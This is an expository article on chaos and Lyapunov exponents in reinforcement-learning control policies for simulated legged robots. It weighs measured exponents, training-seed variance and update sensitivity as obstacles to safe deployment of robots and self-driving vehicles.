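# Chaotic sensitivity in reinforcement-learning policies and the safety of robots and self-driving vehicles

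## What chaos means for a machine run by a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller operates a machine, usually a simulated one at first, and receives a numerical score for what happens. A training program adjusts the controller to raise the score, repeating this over a very large number of attempts. Engineers use the method to make legged robots walk, and researchers have applied it to self-driving vehicles.

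Some of the resulting controllers are extremely sensitive to small differences in their starting state. Two runs of a simulated walking robot that begin with an imperceptible difference in torso tilt can look quite unlike each other a couple of seconds later. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as chaos in the mathematical sense and argue that it rules out any guarantee of safe behaviour on real hardware, because real sensors are never exact. The opposing view is that nobody needs to predict where a robot's knee will be in two seconds, as long as the robot stays on its feet. To judge between these views, it helps to know precisely what chaos is and how to measure it.

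### Learning a policy

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) introduces the field with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints that has to run as far as it can within a time limit. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant. Young and Pugeault use 18 numbers for this robot: the position, angle and velocities of the torso, and the angle and angular velocity of each joint. A physical robot can't access its state directly, so it works from an *observation*, the readings from its sensors. The *action* is the command for the next step, which for the Half-Cheetah is the set of torques at the joints.

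After each step comes a *reward*, a number that the designer has defined, for example one that grows with running speed. The *return* is the total reward over a run. Researchers often discount later rewards with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

Young and Pugeault's experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which weights a reward 100 steps away at about 37% of its full value and one 500 steps away at less than 1%.

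The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters until the return is high. Young and Pugeault's training runs took between one and five million steps. Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameter values and the exploratory actions the program tries. The *training seed* is the number that fixes all these choices. Training again with a different seed produces a different policy, even with the same method and task.

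### Policy and machine as one system

Once training is over, the parameters stop changing. Suppose also that the policy is deterministic, so that it always gives the same action in the same state. Let f be the physics of the machine, the function that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Since the policy supplies the action, one can substitute it in:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)))

The right-hand side now depends on the state alone. Policy and machine together form a single dynamical system, the *closed loop*, in which each action shapes the next state that the policy sees. (In open-loop control, by contrast, the machine runs through a fixed list of actions whatever happens to it.)

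Sensitivity depends on both the machine and the policy. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target, measured in one dimension, grows by 20% per step if left alone, and a policy subtracts some multiple of the deviation each step. If the policy subtracts half the deviation, the closed loop multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 each step, and it dies away. If the policy subtracts two and a half times the deviation, the physics is the same but the factor is 1.2 − 2.5 = −1.3, so the machine overshoots by more each step.

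A linear loop like this one can settle, grow without bound or, at the boundary between the two, keep oscillating, but it cannot be chaotic. Chaos requires nonlinearity, which neural networks and feet hitting the ground both introduce, but it doesn't require randomness. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) criticize work on reinforcement learning for often treating chaos as noise. Two runs from an identical state will differ in a noisy system but match exactly in a deterministic chaotic one. Chaotic runs diverge when their starting states differ even slightly, as they always do on a physical machine.

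### Lyapunov exponents

The standard measure of this sensitivity is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, λ. Start the closed loop from two states a tiny distance d(0) apart and follow the distance d(t) between the trajectories. On average, while the distance remains small,

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

Formally, λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0)) as the initial distance d(0) shrinks to zero and then t goes to infinity. The two trajectories separate exponentially if λ is positive, but if it is negative they converge and the effect of the disturbance on the closed loop dies out.

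Two trajectories can separate exponentially while both stay within a bounded range. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, s(t+1) = m · s(t) · (1 − s(t)). When m = 4, λ is ln 2, so small gaps double at each step on average. If one copy starts at 0.3000 and another at 0.3001, then after twelve steps the first is at about 0.55 and the second at about 0.15. The gap has grown about four-thousandfold, as twelve doublings would suggest, but both copies always stay between 0 and 1. Almost every starting point also leads to the same long-run distribution of visited values.

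A machine with N state variables has N exponents, one for each independent direction in which a small cloud of starting states can stretch or shrink. The largest is λ. The sum of all N gives the growth rate of the cloud's volume. Young and Pugeault use the two numbers together to sort closed loops into three cases:

| Maximal exponent λ | Sum of exponents | Case | What happens to nearby trajectories |
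|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | stable | they converge |
| positive | negative | chaotic | they separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region |
| positive | positive | unstable | they separate exponentially without such a bound |

In the chaotic case, the cloud stretches in at least one direction while its volume shrinks, so it ends up as a thin sheet or thread folded many times.

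The sum is a convenient stand-in for boundedness, and not a perfect one. The logistic map has a single exponent, which is positive, so its sum is positive too and the table would file it under "unstable", although it stays between 0 and 1 for ever. The error can go the other way: a system that doubles one coordinate and divides another by ten at each step has a shrinking volume and still runs off to infinity. It is safer to hold on to the definition itself. A closed loop is *chaotic* if its nearby trajectories diverge exponentially while staying in a bounded region. (For a walking robot, "bounded" has to refer to posture and speed, since the distance walked naturally keeps growing.)

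A positive λ measured at an unstable equilibrium can also mislead, because a system can have a positive exponent there without being chaotic, as Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) note in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. In one of their examples, the state lies between −1 and 1, and the closed loop multiplies it at each step by a factor greater than 1, stopping at the limits. If the factor is 2, a state that starts at exactly 0 stays there, while one that starts at 0.001 doubles at each step, reaches 1 on the tenth and remains there. The exponent at 0 is ln 2, the same as for the logistic map, but the system is easy to predict because positive starts end at 1 and negative starts end at −1. The sensitivity is confined to the balance point, whereas in a chaotic closed loop it persists along the whole motion.

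### How far ahead anyone can predict

The exponent leads directly to a *prediction horizon*, the number of steps before a measurement error of a given size outgrows a given tolerance. Set error · e^(λT) equal to the tolerance and solve for T:

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / error)

Dreamer V3 is a learning algorithm that trains its policy inside a learned model of the world. Young and Pugeault report an average λ of 0.1614 for it on Walker Walk, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. With an initial error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is ln(10,000)/0.1614, or about 57 steps.

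Any estimate of how fast a change grows depends on the unit of λ. Young and Pugeault define λ using the natural logarithm and count time in simulation steps, so λ is a rate per step. Their plots are consistent with this. Under another policy for the same task, changes of 0.0005 degrees in the torso angle lead to clearly different runs after about 50 steps. A rate of 0.16 per step would multiply such a change by about 3,000 in that time, while a rate ten times lower would only about double it.

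The horizon of 57 steps is about 1.4 seconds if Young and Pugeault used standard steps. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026), which uses a robot from the same family of simulated tasks, gives the length of a Walker episode as 25 seconds. Young and Pugeault's episodes have 1,000 steps, so each step would last 0.025 seconds.

Better sensors extend the prediction horizon only slightly. The horizon grows with the logarithm of the sensor's accuracy, so a sensor ten times as accurate adds only ln(10)/0.1614, or about 14 steps, which is roughly a third of a second. Doubling the horizon would require either reducing the error ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, or halving the Lyapunov exponent λ.

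These figures are rough. The state mixes metres, radians and velocities, so a distance of 1 has no single physical meaning. If that distance were entirely in one joint angle, it would be 57 degrees, a very generous tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon drops to 43 steps. The exponential formula also stops working once the gap is no longer small compared with the region in which the robot moves. λ is a long-run average, so the gap may grow faster or slower over a short stretch, which matters when verifying a policy.

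The horizon limits only an observer who measures the state once and then forecasts the motion. The policy itself gets a new observation at every step, and the λ in the formula already includes the effect of its corrections. Short forecasts also remain possible. Over twenty steps, or half a second, an error of 0.0001 grows about 25-fold, to 0.0025, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

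### Sensitivity to the state, to training and to the reward

People who call reinforcement learning "unstable" or "sensitive" may mean different things. Chaos concerns how two runs of the same fully trained policy on the same machine differ when they start in slightly different states.

Sensitivity to the training seed concerns differences between two policies. Training with the same method but two different seeds might produce one robot that runs and another that hops, and this *run-to-run divergence* can be large even if each robot recovers from every small push. A small update to a policy's parameters also produces a new policy, and Wang and colleagues start from the common observation that such updates can greatly change performance.

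The two phenomena are separate but related, because chaos in the running machine can make training erratic. Wang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies under some smoothness conditions, there is a finite limit on how steeply the return can change with the parameters only if λ is below −ln γ. Above that threshold the return can be a fractal function of the parameters, jagged at every scale, with no gradient for the training program to follow. For γ = 0.99 the threshold is only about 0.01, and Dreamer V3's exponent on Walker Walk is 16 times that. At those values, making a parameter change ten thousand times smaller reduces the theoretical bound on its effect by less than half. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual effect may be much smaller.

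Sensitivity to the reward is different again. The designer changes what the policy is trained to maximise, say by raising the penalty for using energy, and runs training again to find a policy for the new goal. If a slightly higher penalty produced a robot that stands still instead of running, the designer would have a serious problem, but neither robot would have to be chaotic.

A manufacturer that ships one frozen policy can measure that policy's λ. Changes to the training seed or reward don't affect its customers until it retrains the policy.

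Chaos differs from an adversarial attack because any tiny error is enough to change the motion, even if nobody chose it. An attacker picks the perturbation that does the most harm, and often applies a new one at every step.

### Safe sets and invariant sets

Defining danger requires a *safe set*, the states the machine is allowed to be in, because none of the quantities so far measures danger. For a walking robot, the safe set might be every state with the torso above a certain height, and for a car, every state in which it is clear of obstacles. The designer chooses this set, and its definition does not involve λ.

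An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. One example is a chaotic system's attractor, the bounded region where it settles. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe how the attractor confines trajectories even as they diverge from each other. If a machine starts inside an invariant set that lies wholly within the safe set, it stays safe for all time, however large λ is.

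Whether a chaotic system is safe depends on where the safety limits lie, as the logistic map shows. With m = 4, the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant, so if every value in it is safe, the system is both chaotic and safe. If values below 0.05 count as a crash, the copy that started at 0.3000 crashes on its fourth step, at about 0.02. The exponent is the same in both cases. A stable closed loop does not guarantee safety either, because it can converge to an unsafe state, such as a car hitting a wall. Bounded motion can also be unsafe, since a robot that has fallen over and is thrashing on the floor still moves within a bounded region.

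A classical tool for finding invariant sets is the Lyapunov function, which is different from the Lyapunov exponent. It assigns each state a number, like an energy, that never rises as the closed loop runs, so all states with a value below some level form an invariant set. A weaker condition is enough for safety alone. The value may rise and fall inside the set, even chaotically, as long as no step carries it above the level. Vernade and colleagues warn that constructing such functions is hard and takes skill and experience. It is harder still for real machines, because gusts, bumps and sensor errors keep pushing the state off the predicted path, and a set that is invariant without those disturbances may not be invariant with them.

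## The case that chaotic policies are unsafe to deploy

A robot's joint encoders and gyroscopes always read slightly wrong, and a policy that acts on such a reading puts the robot in a slightly different state from the one it would otherwise have reached. In a chaotic closed loop, that difference grows. Young and Pugeault conclude that an undetectably small error can greatly change the total reward, so a policy with a good average can still have a very bad run. They also conclude that even when the total reward hardly changes, nobody can predict what the machine will do in the long run, so nobody can guarantee that it will behave safely.

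The argument is strongest for machines whose worst run matters more than their average one. Testers can try only a finite number of starting states. In a stable loop, each test also covers nearby starts, since their runs converge on the one tested, but in a chaotic loop a start between two tested ones may lead to a run unlike either, however closely the testers space them. Exhaustive testing is impractical because the state of the two-legged Walker robot has 18 numbers, and trying just ten values of each would take 10¹⁸ runs. Young and Pugeault add that an attacker could exploit the sensitivity by repeatedly nudging the machine towards whichever trajectory earns the least reward.

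In *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Young (2026) argues that engineers rarely use reinforcement learning in real-world systems, and that a key reason is that the learned policies take no account of how predictable the closed loop is. Young considers even policies that perform well unsuitable for deployment without guaranteed predictability.

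The explanation for why deployment is rare is open to doubt. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) describe training in simulation and then transferring to hardware as an emerging leading approach in robotics, and they got policies running on six robot platforms in under eight weeks. These were research trials, far from certified products, but the robots did have imperfect sensors.

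### Measuring trained policies

The main evidence is an experiment that Young and Pugeault published in 2024. They trained policies with Dreamer V3 and with two algorithms that learn directly from stored experience of the task, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (TD3). The seven tasks came from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a standard collection of simulated control problems. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a test run lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible undiscounted return is 1,000. They trained each algorithm on each task with three seeds, which produced 63 policies, and also tested a controller that takes no action.

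To estimate the exponents of a policy, they used a method from 1980 by the physicist Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues:

1. Take a starting state and make one displaced copy for each state dimension, 0.0001 away from the original. The Walker needs 18 copies.
2. Run the original and all the copies for ten steps under the same policy.
3. Record the logarithm of how much each displacement has grown or shrunk.
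4. Make the displacements perpendicular to each other again, reset their lengths to 0.0001, and continue from there.
5. After 1,000 steps, average the logarithms to get a rate per step for each direction.

For instance, if a displacement grows fivefold over ten steps, that stretch contributes ln(5)/10, or about 0.16 per step. Without step 4, all the displacements would turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and the method would find only the largest exponent. The displacements would also stop being small. At 0.16 per step, 1,000 steps of unchecked growth would multiply a displacement by about 10⁷⁰, which is impossible for a robot that moves within a bounded range of postures.

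Young and Pugeault repeated the procedure from 20 starting states for each policy. The simulations contain no randomness, so every difference between two runs comes from the displacement. Nobody can return a physical robot to the same state, to within 0.0001, eighteen times every ten steps, so the exponents describe simulated machines. Friction, flexing parts and motor delays could make a real machine's exponents higher or lower.

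The table sets out the results. The last two columns are for Dreamer V3.

| Task | State dimensions | What earns reward | SAC and TD3 | λ, Dreamer V3 | Return, Dreamer V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass: move a dot to a target | 4 | being inside the target | stable | 0.0326 | 869.5 |
| Cartpole Balance: keep a pole upright on a cart | 4 | holding the system in place | stable | 0.0249 | 978.6 |
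| Cartpole Swingup: swing the pole up first | 4 | holding the system in place | stable | 0.0149 | 781.4 |
| Walker Stand | 18 | torso upright and high enough | chaotic | 0.1688 | 973.0 |
| Walker Walk | 18 | the same, plus forward speed | chaotic | 0.1614 | 948.6 |
| Walker Run | 18 | the same, plus forward speed | chaotic | 0.1345 | 646.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 18 | forward speed | chaotic | 0.0337 | 737.7 |

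All three algorithms produced chaotic control loops on the four tasks with legged robots. On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 were stable but Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. Its cart and pole kept circling within a region of high reward without settling. With Dreamer V3, the gap between nearby trajectories doubles about every four steps on Walker Stand but only about every 47 on Cartpole Swingup. It grows at almost the same rate on Cheetah Run as on Pointmass, so a more complicated body doesn't always mean faster divergence.

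The controller that takes no action had an exponent of zero on every task. Young and Pugeault infer that the policies themselves change the stability of the system, and this seems right. But the comparison is weak for legged robots. A Walker that receives no commands collapses, and two that start in nearly the same state will probably end up lying on the floor in nearly the same state. Any controller that keeps the robot upright might have a higher exponent. Running the same procedure on a hand-designed walking controller would show how much of the chaos comes from reinforcement learning and how much from walking.

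Walker Stand is hard to reconcile with this argument. It has the highest exponent in the table, yet its return is 973 out of 1,000. The reward depends on the torso being upright and high enough, so the robot must have stood successfully for almost all of the average run. Young and Pugeault write of the chaotic tasks that "the system cannot correct itself after a single inaccurate observation". That is true of the exact trajectory, which the robot never returns to, but the policy plainly does correct the robot's posture.

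However, high average returns don't show that a policy's worst runs are safe. Young and Pugeault compare the three algorithms' returns using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A policy could fail badly in one run out of ten and still look excellent by that measure.

### When the reward diverges too

Young and Pugeault's most striking demonstration is the set of Walker Walk runs that diverge after a change of 0.0005 degrees in the torso angle. If the torso were a metre long, its top would move by less than a hundredth of a millimetre, yet under this policy, which they trained with SAC, the total rewards end up clearly different. In a related test they displaced the starting state in one fixed direction by varying amounts and plotted the total reward against the size of the displacement. The result was jagged. The policy did well on average,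 but some displacements reduced the return severely while others of nearly the same size did no harm. (Young and Pugeault link this to the theorem of Wang and colleagues on fractal returns, although the theorem concerns changes to the policy's parameters.)

Young and Pugeault also computed a Lyapunov exponent for the reward. They treated the sequence of rewards in a run as a one-dimensional trajectory and measured how fast the sequences from two nearby starting states separate. Because the reward is always between 0 and 1, they count a sequence with a positive exponent as chaotic.

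The reward exponents were positive on the three Walker tasks and Cheetah Run, and negative on Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks. Dreamer V3 therefore combined chaotic motion with stable rewards on the simpler tasks. In Pointmass, for example, the reward is 1 anywhere inside the target, so two dots that follow different paths within it earn the same reward. Here chaos does not lower the reward the designer chose, and only the second of Young and Pugeault's conclusions, the one about unpredictability, still applies.

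A positive reward exponent is also weaker evidence of harm than it may sound, because it measures how fast small differences grow, not how large they become. A reward that varies irregularly between 0.95 and 1 can have the same exponent as one that ranges between 0 and 1. Two robots that walk equally well but out of step will earn different rewards at any given instant but nearly the same total. Total reward shows whether divergence hurts performance, so the jagged plot is better evidence than the exponents, although it covers only one algorithm on one task.

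### Why the motion diverges

Young and Pugeault noted in 2024 that the stable loops all came from tasks that reward holding the system in a fixed place. In *GIFT* (2026), they explain this by arguing that a reward function implicitly determines which dimensions of the state the policy has to control. If the reward depends on only some of them, training does not reward the policy for correcting deviations in the others, which can then drift. They argue that stable convergence emerges only when the reward constrains every dimension.

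Their main example is Humanoid Walk, in which a simulated humanoid with 21 joints, and a state that Tassa and colleagues list as having 54 dimensions, has to walk. According to Young and Pugeault, the reward constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. If a disturbance leaves an arm slightly further forward, the robot loses no reward, so the policy never learns to bring the arm back. The arm's position then affects the body's balance, which affects when the next foot lands.

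This explanation accounts well for the difference between the simple tasks and the legged ones. It also gives a plausible reason for Dreamer V3's chaos on Pointmass, since the reward is flat inside the target and so doesn't constrain the policy there. Its best support is that policies trained further on a reward covering every observed dimension mostly had much lower exponents, though that reward also required the robot to follow one particular motion.

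Missing reward terms explain why the policy leaves some differences uncorrected, but not why those differences would grow exponentially. For example, if two identical Walker robots walk in exactly the same way but one starts a centimetre ahead, it stays a centimetre ahead. The policy never corrects the gap, but the gap doesn't grow, so the Lyapunov exponent in that direction is zero. Chaos also requires something that amplifies differences, such as a foot that lands slightly earlier in one run than in the other, or a neural network whose output changes steeply with its input.

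For Dreamer V3, the number of free dimensions does not explain why Walker Walk diverges faster than Cheetah Run. The two tasks have the same number of state dimensions, but Cheetah Run directly constrains fewer of them because it rewards only forward speed. Its exponent is still only about a fifth of Walker Walk's. Perhaps running fast leaves little choice of gait, so rewarding speed constrains the legs indirectly.

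Rewards for physical robots tend to cover more of the state than these benchmarks. Zakka and colleagues reward legged robots for keeping their joints near a default pose and for matching the height of each foot to the gait cycle, and penalise slipping feet, high torques and abrupt changes of action. During training they also vary the friction and payload, and add noise to the sensor readings. If Young and Pugeault's explanation is right, policies trained this way should be less chaotic than those in their experiments. Measuring the exponents of such policies would test the explanation, and would be more informative about robots in use than further measurements on the Walker.

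### The same tasks in a second simulator

For the 2026 work, Young and Pugeault measured exponents again, this time with SAC and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from data gathered by recent versions of its own policy. They used MuJoCo Playground, in which Zakka and colleagues rebuilt most of the Control Suite to run on graphics processors. The exponents for the Walker came out lower than those for Dreamer V3 two years earlier:

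| Task | Dreamer V3 (2024) | SAC (2026) | PPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0433 | 0.0084 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.0661 | 0.0455 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.0841 | 0.1068 |

Part of the gap may come from the simulator. To make the Walker run faster, Zakka and colleagues set the physics time step to 0.005 seconds, limited the number of contact points to four and capped the solver's iterations per step. These settings affect how the feet meet the ground, where small differences are likely to grow. But the algorithms also differ between the two sets of measurements, and in 2026 Young and Pugeault computed the exponents from derivatives of the dynamics along each run (the Jacobian method), starting from 100 states instead of 20. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. An exponent therefore describes a particular policy in a particular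 simulator and should not be quoted as a property of "walking robots".

The order of the tasks by sensitivity has also changed. For Dreamer V3, standing was the most sensitive task and running the least. For SAC and PPO, running was the most sensitive and standing the least. If sensitivity depended only on which dimensions the reward constrains, the order would be the same for every algorithm.

PPO on Walker Stand is the best example of a policy that performs well on a legged robot and is still predictable in practice. Its average return was 959, close to Dreamer V3's. Its exponent is 0.0084, so an initial error of 0.0001 takes about 1,100 steps to grow to 1, which is longer than the whole run. For Dreamer V3, the same growth takes 55 steps. Both exponents are positive, so a classification by sign puts the two policies in the same class, even though an observer could forecast PPO's behavior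 for the entire run and Dreamer V3's for little more than a second.

The estimates are also imprecise because there are only three seeds per combination. The 95% confidence interval for SAC on Walker Stand runs from about 0.012 to 0.075, which corresponds to a prediction horizon between roughly 120 and 800 steps. Measuring from more starting states wouldn't narrow the interval much, because it reflects differences between separately trained policies.

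A low exponent doesn't show that a policy is good either. PPO largely failed to learn the humanoid tasks, with a return of about 28 out of 1,000 on Humanoid Walk, and its exponent there was only 0.0117. A robot that stays on the floor is predictable even though it has failed the task. SAC learned to walk, with an average return of 920, and its exponent was 0.1918, higher than any of Dreamer V3's in the earlier experiment. The SAC policy fits Young and Pugeault's argument much better than the standing Walker does, because they report that the SAC humanoids often fell over and attribute the falls to the unstable dynamics.

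## The case that training runs are the larger source of unpredictability

The wide confidence interval for SAC on Walker Stand came from differences between training runs. Some researchers regard such differences as a major obstacle to deployment, and they arguably matter more than chaos. The same algorithm, reward and simulator can produce different controllers, so tests of one controller may be a poor guide to the next.

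### The seed studies of 2017 to 2019

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained policies for two simulated robots, the Half-Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They ran the same algorithm ten times on each, changing only the seed, then randomly split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two averages differed significantly for the Half-Cheetah (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different algorithms, but not for the Hopper. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) reported the Half-Cheetah test with identical statistics later that year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, so the second paper is not an independent confirmation.

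One split shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often. Still, researchers at the time commonly compared algorithms on five runs or fewer, and Islam and colleagues pointed out that some well-known code included a tool for finding the best seed. Readers could not always tell whether an algorithm scored higher because it was better or because it was run with lucky seeds.

A seed fixes several random choices at once. To separate them, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of deep Q-learning whose runs were all identical. Deep Q-learning is an algorithm that learns to predict the return of each possible action. They then reintroduced one source of randomness at a time and trained five policies for each source on the Atari game Breakout.

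| The only source of randomness | Standard deviation of final scores, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| which stored experiences each update uses | 7% |
| rounding on the graphics processor | 12% |
| exploratory actions | 17% |
| the game itself | 38% |
| initial network weights | 44% |

The rounding figure is the most surprising because the five policies started with the same weights, explored with the same random numbers and played the same deterministic game. Differences in the last digits of the arithmetic alone spread their final scores by 12%. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a cascade in which a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one action, which leads to different experience for the algorithm to learn from. The cascade resembles chaos, but it happens during training and not in the finished closed loop.

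Each row covers five policies, too few to make the order of the rows reliable. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each run by its best policy instead of its last, the figure for stored experiences rose from 7% to 21%, largely because of one outlier. The evidence is firmer that recording the seed does not guarantee that a developer can recreate a policy, since even the fully deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines with different hardware and software.

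Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, found that some of the variation blamed on seeds comes from differences between games played by the same policy. They trained policies for five Atari games with ten seeds per algorithm and had each policy play 100 games. In some cases all ten policies had much the same spread of scores, so the variation lay within each policy. In Space Invaders, the scores had two separate peaks when pooled across seeds. In Q\*bert, one algorithm's individual policies had two peaks each, and the overall mean was among the rarest scores. An experimenter who tests each policy only a few times can easily mistake one policy's variability for a difference between seeds.

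### Run-to-run divergence

These studies compared scores, and two controllers can earn the same score in different ways. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the actions instead. Their measure of run-to-run divergence is

V = average of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) over pairs of runs i, j and over states s

where πᵢ(·|s) is the distribution of actions that run i's policy would choose from in state s, and D measures how different two such distributions are. The states are those that the trained policies actually visit. This is sensible for safety, since two walking policies that disagree only about what to do upside down on the ceiling are the same for practical purposes.

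For D, Hussing and colleagues use the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The policies in their experiments produce a bell curve of possible commands for each joint. If two bell curves have the same width σ and their centres are a distance Δ apart, the KL divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). Centres one width apart give 0.5, and centres ten widths apart give 50. The total divergence is the sum of the values for all the joints.

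A training method that always produced the same useless policy would score a perfect zero, so the measure makes sense only alongside the return. Wider bell curves also lower the score, even when their centres don't move. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the actions that different policies took over the first 100 steps of a run.

Two algorithms were trained on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds each. Both earned high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. A modified training method, QED, cut this divergence about a hundredfold without lowering the average return, so the tasks do not require policies to differ this much.

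Hussing and colleagues took three Cheetah Run policies from ordinary training, started them all in the same state and let each act for 25 steps. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

Chaos could not produce such a difference so quickly. The three policies started with no error, and even an initial error of 0.0001 would grow to only about 0.0002 in 25 steps at Dreamer V3's exponent for this task, 0.0337 per step. Hussing and colleagues' policies act once every two simulation steps, but even over 50 steps the error would stay below 0.001.

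Over a longer run the comparison is less one-sided. With Dreamer V3's exponent on Walker Walk, the same error grows into a large difference within a couple of seconds. But two runs of one policy usually share a gait, an average speed and a tendency to fall, while two policies trained from different seeds may share none of these. The logistic map is similar in that almost every starting point leads to the same long-run distribution. The best argument for treating training as the larger source of unpredictability is that statistics from many runs of a chaotic policy can predict its future runs but need not apply to a different policy. The argument weakens if one policy can settle into two kinds of motion, such as walking and lying on the floor, and a tiny difference determines which one occurs.

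Many tasks have several valid solutions, as Hussing and colleagues acknowledge, but variety between runs becomes dangerous when some solutions have weaknesses that training does not reveal. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and some seeds produced policies that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot, because it needs precise timing and a gripper that behaves exactly as modelled. Training by imitation has similar problems. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that policies trained from different seeds differed by about 1% in prediction error, but by more than chance would explain in how often they started a physical arm moving.

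### How one update can change the return

A developer can get a different controller without changing the random seed, because training updates the policy thousands of times. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a single update can matter.

Researchers saved 600 policies from three algorithms at various points in training. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and gave each copy one ordinary training update on a different batch of data. Each copy then ran for up to 1,000 steps from the same starting state. The policies and the simulator were deterministic at this stage, so the spread in returns came entirely from the updates.

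Policies with the same average return after an update could differ widely in how much their returns varied from one update to another. To measure the bad cases, Rahn and colleagues counted how many updated copies of a policy earned less than half the most common return among those copies. For many policies almost none did, but for the worst policies about one in ten did.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing copies of the same policy and found that the two usually collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing copy made a sudden misstep. Average reward early in the run would therefore not have predicted the failure. In a two-legged walking task, the misstep ended the run. The Half-Cheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

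Videos of the Hopper suggest that the vulnerable policies share an unstable gait. One policy with many bad updates moved in a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while another with a similar return stayed upright and was more robust. Comparing the 1,000 updated copies revealed this difference in robustness, which the policies' own returns did not show. Rahn and colleagues conclude that developers should not simply deploy whatever policy they have when training ends.

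Rahn and colleagues also blended pairs of policies by averaging their parameters in varying proportions. The return almost never collapsed when both policies came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but it often did when they came from different runs. They suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. This is plausible, but the collapse does not prove it, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. A blend of their parameters would then be useless even though the two networks behaved identically.

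If the suggestion is right, continuing to train an existing policy is a smaller change than retraining from a new seed. It is still not safe, because the sudden failures came from single updates within one run.

### The theorem behind the jagged return

The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect this sensitivity in a chaotic closed loop. It concerns the discounted return J(θ) of a deterministic policy with parameters θ, over a run that never ends. They assume that the states stay in a bounded region and that the physics, the reward and the policy are all Lipschitz continuous there, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. They also assume that the gap between two trajectories grows no faster than a constant times e^(λt). If λ is greater than −ln γ, then for small changes in the parameters

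|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C · ‖θ′ − θ‖^p, where p = −ln γ / λ

A function that obeys such a bound is *Hölder continuous* with exponent p. When p is 1, the function is Lipschitz continuous, and halving the change in θ halves the bound. When p is below 1, the slope can be infinite. For example, the square root function, which has p = ½, has infinite slope at zero.

The formula comes from a race between divergence and discounting. It is easiest to follow for a small change δ in the starting state, which Wang and colleagues treat first. The gap grows as δ · e^(λt) and reaches a size of about 1 after T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps, which is the prediction horizon for a tolerance of 1. Until then, the difference in discounted reward at step t is at most proportional to δ · e^(λt) · γ^t. If λ exceeds −ln γ, these differences keep growing, and the last and largest is about γ^T. After T the two runs may have nothing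 in common, but discounting limits everything that follows to about γ^T/(1 − γ). Both parts of the run therefore contribute an amount proportional to γ^T, and substituting for T gives

γ^T = δ^(−ln γ / λ)

The guarantee depends on how much discounted reward remains when prediction fails. The argument is similar for a change in parameters, because a slightly different policy takes a slightly different action at each step, and each action shifts the state a little.

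At γ = 0.99, the exponents that Young and Pugeault measured give very different guarantees:

| Closed loop | λ | Hölder exponent p | How many times smaller the change must be to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Walker Stand | 0.0084 | 1 | 2 |
| Dreamer V3, Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Dreamer V3, Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Dreamer V3, Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.062 | 68,000 |

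PPO's exponent on Walker Stand is positive but below the threshold of about 0.01, so the steepness of the return is still bounded. For Walker Walk, this guarantee is nearly useless.

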